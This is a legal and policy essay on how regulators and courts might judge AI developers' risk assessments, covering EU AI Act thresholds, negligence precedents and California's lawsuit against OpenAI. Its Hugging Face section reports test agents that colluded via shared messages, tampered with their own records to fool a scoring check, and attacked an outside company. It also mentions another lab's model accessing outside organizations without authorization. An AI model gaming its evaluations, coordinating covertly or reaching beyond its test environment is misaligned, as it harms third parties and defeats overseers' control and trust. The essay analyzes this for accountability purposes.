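ESM3's reported training computation is 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about a ninth of the EU's threshold. The Act lets the Commission designate models below the threshold and lists biological sequences among the kinds of data to consider. But only a general-purpose model can carry systemic risk, and under the Commission's guidelines, the ability to generate language is a sign of a general-purpose model. ESM3 works with proteins instead of human language. A criterion in non-binding guidelines therefore makes it hard for the Commission to designate ESM3, even though the legislature gave it the power to designate models below the threshold.

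Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission designate ESM3 anyway and revise its guidelines, neither of which requires new legislation. They also consider amending the Act so that a model could be classified as posing systemic risk without being general-purpose, which would be more robust but much slower. Export controls could cover sales abroad but would do little to stop an attacker inside the EU.

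Carey doubts that any computing threshold can work well, because a model below it may still be dangerous if a company builds it into critical infrastructure. The computing used in the largest training runs has been growing at least fourfold a year, so a developer that started at ESM3's level and grew at that rate would pass the threshold in under two years.

The threshold can still determine who must begin an assessment, though these are good reasons not to treat it as a measure of danger. Missing a dangerous model could cause a far greater loss than making a developer pay to test a harmless one, so the regulator needs a usable power to add models. A lower threshold could also trigger a brief screening. Carey counts 63 models at the 10^24 level in December 2024, so even a screening would need to be cheap.

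A harm threshold is less precise than it looks because applying it still takes judgment. Suppose Birch's assessors think an attack on a city's water supply would probably kill 45 people, which is below California's threshold of more than 50 deaths. If there is also a 1 in 10 chance that the warning system would fail and 500 people would die, Birch has to decide whether that is a "material" risk of passing the threshold. A rule could help by requiring assessors to use a cautious estimate of the death toll instead of the most likely one.

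Codes and standards can supply that kind of detail, but they tend to follow the structure of the law behind them. Under the AI Act, each developer assesses the risks of its own model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes failures that arise when many institutions use models with similar training data or designs. It would judge systemic risk by its scale, whether it harms society collectively, whether it can be reversed, and how easily it spreads. If 20 banks' AI agents misread the same news and sell at once, the market could crash even though each model passed its own assessment. A standard could turn such a crash into a scenario that every developer has to test, but standards bodies often take years to agree. A code can change faster, but a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the legal duties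 that the standard covers.

A safe harbor would give Alder the most certainty. If the law listed 300 tests and protected any company that passed them, Alder would know when it had done enough. But it would have little reason to run any further test, even one that might reveal the danger. The protection should therefore end once a company learns of a serious danger that the tests miss. It should also cover only fines, so that a regulator could still stop a release that passed every test.

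Regulators could also answer questions about particular models. Under American securities law, a company can describe a planned transaction to the regulator's staff, who may reply that they would not recommend enforcement action. An AI developer could submit its margin and its limit before release and ask whether the AI Office objected. This would give Alder and Birch something like the advance decision that the operator at Kalkar received. The answer would protect only a company that had disclosed what it knew, and the AI Office would need enough experts to reply within weeks.

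Independent audits address the worry that companies are assessing themselves. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes two former members of OpenAI's board, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". But an auditor who checks only whether Alder followed its own framework will find that it did, because Alder promised to triple its estimate and then tripled it. It would be better to instruct the auditor to name any serious danger that the framework leaves out and any margin that the auditor would not defend. The auditor would not need the power to block the release, because if Alder went ahead anyway, it could not later claim that it had not been warned.

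## Judging an assessment after a release or an accident

Alder, the company that tripled its estimate and released its model, may have to defend that decision later. The AI Office could ask for the assessment a month after the release, when nothing has gone wrong, or a judge could read it after an accident. Either would have to decide whether the assessment was good enough on the day of the release, even if it later turned out to be wrong. Whether an accident has happened doesn't settle this, because luck affects the outcome of both careful and careless releases.

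### What the file must show

A reviewer has to rely mostly on what the company wrote down at the time. Companies that sign the Code agree to keep records of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after a model reaches the market. A useful file would also include which scenarios the company dropped and why, the evidence for each probability estimate, how it chose its safety margin, and which test result would have stopped the release.

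Courts have long reviewed such files, mostly from public agencies. In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the highway safety agency's decision to cancel a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency had concluded that carmakers would install belts that people could simply detach. The Court found the cancellation arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone, and it refused to accept explanations that lawyers supplied afterwards. A developer would look similarly arbitrary if it left an obvious scenario out of its file and explained the omission only after an accident.

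Judges are far more reluctant to redo the science. A few weeks earlier, the same Court had upheld the NRC's assumption that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful. Nobody could be sure of that, but the NRC had discussed the uncertainty openly and made cautious assumptions elsewhere in its calculation. The Court held that judges must generally be "at their most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontier of science.

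EU judges take a similar approach. *Tetra Laval* (2005) concerned a merger between a maker of drinks cartons and a maker of bottling machines, which the European Commission had blocked because of what it expected the merged company to do. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission had some discretion, but held that judges must check whether its evidence was accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it supported the Commission's conclusion.

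Courts give this deference only to public authorities. If Alder and the AI Office disagree about a safety margin and the scientific question is close, EU judges will probably side with the AI Office. The judges have more freedom with fines, because Article 101 lets the Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase them.

### Who has to prove what

In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court set aside a stricter workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia, because the regulator had not shown that workers faced a significant risk under the old limit. According to the leading opinion, a 1 in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly be insignificant, but a reasonable person might well worry about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapors.

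Both examples concern the risk to one person, which is a poor measure of a catastrophe. A 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a million deaths, spread over 8 billion people, adds about 1 in 800 million to each person's risk of dying that year. A court that considered only individual risk would therefore treat the running example much like the glass of water.

In the EU, the Commission has to prove an infringement before it can fine a company. It would have to show that Alder failed to assess or reduce the risk properly, but not that Alder's model was dangerous. A file that doesn't mention biological weapons would be nearly enough to show that failure. As a signatory of the Code, Alder has also promised to justify its decision to proceed.

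Accident victims have a harder task. In an ordinary negligence case, they must show that the company was probably careless and that its carelessness probably caused their injury. Suppose a model made real attacks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the central estimate for laboratory tasks in the trial with novices. For every 100 attacks that would have succeeded without the model, 140 would succeed with it. The victims of any one attack could show only a 40 in 140 chance, about 29 percent, that it succeeded because of the model. Unless records of the attackers' conversations provided stronger evidence, all the victims could lose, even though the model had caused 40 of the attacks to succeed.

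The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product, eases this burden for products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely, though a 29 percent chance might still be too low to count as likely.

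### How hindsight changes the picture

In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood. About three quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Another group learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and most of them found the city negligent. Telling people to guard against hindsight made little difference.

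English judges recognized the problem of hindsight in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). Two men were paralyzed after spinal anesthetics in 1947 because disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules through invisible cracks. Doctors did not then know that this could happen. Lord Justice Denning refused to look at the accident "with 1954 spectacles", and the hospital was not liable. A hospital that stored ampoules the same way in 1954 could not have pleaded ignorance of the risk.

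A reviewer can still learn something about the estimate from an accident. Before the release, a reviewer might have been 90 percent sure that the annual chance of catastrophe was 1 in 100,000 and 10 percent sure that it was 1 in 1,000. If the catastrophe happened in the first year, the reviewer should become about 92 percent sure of the higher figure, since it made the event 100 times as likely. This inference about the model is sound, but to find the company negligent, the reviewer would also need to show that the company could have reached the higher figure, or at least seen the need for more care, with the evidence it had or should have gathered before the release.

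### A cricket ball, a splinter and an oil spill

English lawyers usually learn how negligence law treats small risks from three cases. In one of them, *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit Bessie Stone just after she stepped out of her garden gate in Manchester in August 1947. A batsman had struck it about 100 yards, over a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch. Players had hit perhaps six balls into the road in about 30 years. The House of Lords held that the club was not liable because, although it could foresee another ball reaching the road, the chance of one hitting somebody was so small that a reasonable club could ignore it.

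Lord Reid, one of the judges, added two qualifications. The seriousness of the likely injury counts as well as its probability, and a club that cannot play on its ground without creating a substantial risk should not play there at all, however difficult it would be to reduce that risk.

*Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951) shows how severity affects an employer's duty when the probability of an accident stays the same. Paris, a garage worker, was already blind in one eye, and his employer knew it. He was hammering at a rusty bolt under a vehicle when a splinter of metal flew into his good eye and blinded him. A splinter was no more likely to hit Paris than anyone else, but losing an eye would leave him completely blind, while most workers would still have the other. By three votes to two, the House of Lords held that the employer had to take the graver injury into account when deciding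 whether to provide goggles, even though employers did not usually provide them for that work.

The third case, *Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), was an Australian appeal to the Privy Council in London. In 1951, engineers on a ship called the *Wagon Mound* carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. It drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire, and badly damaged two other ships. Oil of that kind is very hard to light on water, and the trial judge thought a fire possible only in very exceptional circumstances. The Privy Council still held the ship's operator liable. Lord Reid explained that a reasonable person ignores even a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The engineers only had to stop the spill, which was wasting the ship's oil.

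An earlier case over the same fire had ended the opposite way five years before. The owner of the wharf sued and lost because, on the evidence in that case, nobody could have foreseen the fire. Its lawyers had a reason not to argue otherwise. If the fire was foreseeable, the wharf's own welders should have stopped work, and under local law at the time, that carelessness could have defeated the claim. The shipowners in the later case didn't have this problem, and they brought better evidence of the danger. A court's finding on foreseeability can therefore depend on whether the party suing has a reason to prove it.

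Alder could not rely on *Bolton* just because a 1 in 100,000 chance is small. The club ignored a risk of injury to one passer-by, and it had 30 years of matches to support its estimate of the odds. If Alder had skipped a test that cost a few thousand dollars, *Wagon Mound (No 2)* would count heavily against it. But if the only useful precaution was a six-month delay that cost $300 million, that case would be much less helpful, and the judge would have to weigh the cost against the risk, roughly as in the Hand formula.

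### Liability without carelessness

For some activities, a court does not have to judge the assessment. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir broke through old shafts and flooded a neighbor's mine. The mill owner had hired contractors and had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords made him pay. American courts developed this into strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution.

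Severity can make up for low probability here too. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, explains that an activity can be abnormally dangerous even if an accident is fairly unlikely, provided the possible harm is great enough, as with a nuclear explosion. The newer Restatement (Third) requires that the activity pose a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common use. Training the most capable models is uncommon, but competent assessors disagree about whether a highly significant risk remains after reasonable care.

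The best-known argument for keeping strict liability narrow is Judge Richard Posner's opinion in a 1990 case about a railway car that leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago. Posner reasoned that if care can prevent an accident, negligence law already gives companies the right incentive. This argument is weaker for AI, because a court may be unable to tell whether a developer tested carefully. Under strict liability the court doesn't have to decide that, but victims still have to prove causation, and a company still can't pay more than it owns.

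The law professor Gabriel Weil tried to solve that last problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that came close to causing a harm too large for anyone to compensate. The damages would reflect the uninsurable risk the company took, even if its conduct had not been malicious or reckless.

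In the running example, the expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million a year, valuing each life at $10 million. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance each year of a related accident that does $20 million of damage. For the company to bear the full expected cost of the catastrophe, courts would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages for each of these smaller accidents. That threat would give the company a reason to prevent both kinds of accident, and a company worth $20 billion could pay the award.

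The proposal faces large obstacles. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the U.S. Supreme Court wrote in 2003 that few awards more than nine times the ordinary damages would satisfy the Constitution. This award would be 500 times the ordinary damages. Weil can reply that in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) the Court upheld an award of about 526 times the actual damages, and that the leading opinion relied on the much larger harm the conduct could have caused. But that company had acted in bad faith, and the harm it might have caused was worth millions of dollars rather than the trillions at issue here. The sum also depends on the unknown probability, and would run from $100 million to $1 trillion across the assessors' range. The proposal also does not address a catastrophe that arrives without a smaller accident first.

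### What happened at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was the kind of smaller accident Weil had in mind. OpenAI was testing how well tens of thousands of agents could exploit flaws in software. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another through a shared service, and began to leave messages. Over about five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

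Greenblatt (2026) explained in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had a cheat that worked on any of the tasks within four hours. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they got their answers, so they spent days on ways to fool it, including tampering with their own records, and attacked Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. They were wrong about the check, so the original cheat would probably have succeeded. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks.

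METR's report gives strong evidence of what the agents did but much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI had been careful. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover, and their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes, and a later attack by agents on its systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

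METR has since called for fuller investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. A court judging whether OpenAI took enough care would want much the same information.

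A commenter on the LessWrong page for the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to OpenAI's terms and wanted investigators to have the access that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has after an American plane crash. The comparison is also useful because federal law keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so that people can help find the cause of a crash without helping to build a case against themselves. METR's investigators admitted to a similar worry, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone in. If AI investigators had legal powers to demand evidence, they would depend less on a company's goodwill.

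### What OpenAI could have foreseen

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, even one of the investigators reported being surprised by the incident. That would help a defense lawyer, because it seems harsh to blame OpenAI for not expecting 700 agents to organize an attack on another company when someone who studies AI risk for a living did not expect it either.

But a developer that tests agents on hacking tasks can foresee that one might get out of its test environment and attack something outside. OpenAI did not need to foresee the message board as well, because a precaution against one agent would have given some protection against 700. It is more useful to ask what OpenAI knew by early July. METR mentions that the period OpenAI put in scope began on June 26 to include "precursor activity". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction,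 Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. It adds that OpenAI, by its own account, discovered the loss of control only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later.

If those allegations are true, it would be a weak defense to argue that the danger was clear only in hindsight. Warning signs had already appeared, so a court would not need to imagine what a careful company might have predicted. The remaining dispute would be over how clear those signs looked at the time, among everything else that a company running tens of thousands of agents has to monitor.

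### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. The complaint's title page cites two older California laws, on unfair business practices and public nuisances, but not SB 53. Neither law has a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which matters because nobody died at Hugging Face.

The public nuisance claim is that OpenAI's testing endangers infrastructure, institutions and the public. The other claim rests largely on California's allegation that OpenAI misled people when it said it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices. The state also wants civil penalties, which can reach $2,500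 per violation under the unfair practices law.

The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in an environment it should have known was flawed, without enough oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes some of its public models' safeguards during experiments. There can be good reasons to do so, since testing a model's full abilities requires turning the safeguards off. But a company that removes one layer of protection knows that the remaining layers matter more, much as Stepney's council knew that Paris had only one good eye.

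California says in its complaint that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and has refused to give details of all the incidents. These incidents would suggest that monitoring works if they were brief and staff caught them at once, but that it doesn't if staff found them only later. A judge can't tell which without the details, so the dispute about disclosure may prove as important as the hack.

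OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against instructions. The first point may help OpenAI with the public, but it could also hurt the company in court, because a problem that every lab has identified is foreseeable. The employer in *Paris* lost even though it could say that nobody else provided goggles. The improvements are more useful to OpenAI, since a judge has less reason to order a company to do what it is already doing.

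The nuisance claim will probably be the hardest for the state. California courts require an interference with public rights to be substantial and unreasonable, which involves weighing the harm against the usefulness of the activity. In 2017 a state appeals court largely upheld an order making three companies, which had promoted lead paint while knowing it was dangerous, pay to deal with it in older homes before it poisoned children. Bonta can argue that unsafe testing is a similar ongoing danger. OpenAI can answer that the paint was already on the walls, whereas future break-ins are only a possibility. It can also cite Oklahoma's highest court, which in 2021 threw out a $465 million opioid judgment because it thought the state had stretched nuisance law too far.

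A week after filing the lawsuit, Bonta repeated in a newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). No ruling had been reported by early December.

### The Commission's inquiry and the research exemption

The European Commission is looking at OpenAI and at Anthropic, whose model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

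On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. As of December 6, the Commission had therefore not accused OpenAI or Anthropic of breaking the law.

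Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. On a plain reading, an experiment on an unreleased model is outside the Act, even if it goes badly.

The Commission has at least three possible answers. First, Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. That word would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Second, the exclusion may not cover every model involved. METR lists GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model among those in the tests, and if a model was already on sale in the EU, a new test of it came after its release. Third, Article 2(8) does not exclude testing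 in real-world conditions. This answer is the weakest, because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and nobody planned such a trial here.

The argument from Article 55 seems the best. It is consistent with the exclusion if providers must deal with the dangers of developing a model before they put it on the market. But a company that never released its most dangerous model would then have no duties under the Act for that model, even if its agents attacked a hospital. The companies' promises under the Code also cover development, which may be awkward for them, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act's scope. If EU judges read the exclusion broadly, only the legislature could close the gap.

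### Signs of a defective assessment

Some defects are visible in the file before anyone argues about the science.

- The company dropped a severe scenario without giving a reason. In *Wagon Mound (No 2)*, a small risk of a serious fire was no excuse for inaction because the engineers had no valid reason to ignore it.
- The file contains a single probability with nothing to support it. The club in *Bolton v Stone* could point to about six balls in 30 years. A developer has no such record, so it needs to show a range and the reasoning behind it.
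- There is no safety margin. Stepney's council gave Paris the protection that was usual for men with two good eyes, which left him nothing to fall back on when a splinter flew.
- Nobody reviewed the assessment after a near miss. If California proves that OpenAI's agents were already escaping in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and that the tests went on without a fresh look at the risk, OpenAI will find it very hard to call the attack unforeseeable.
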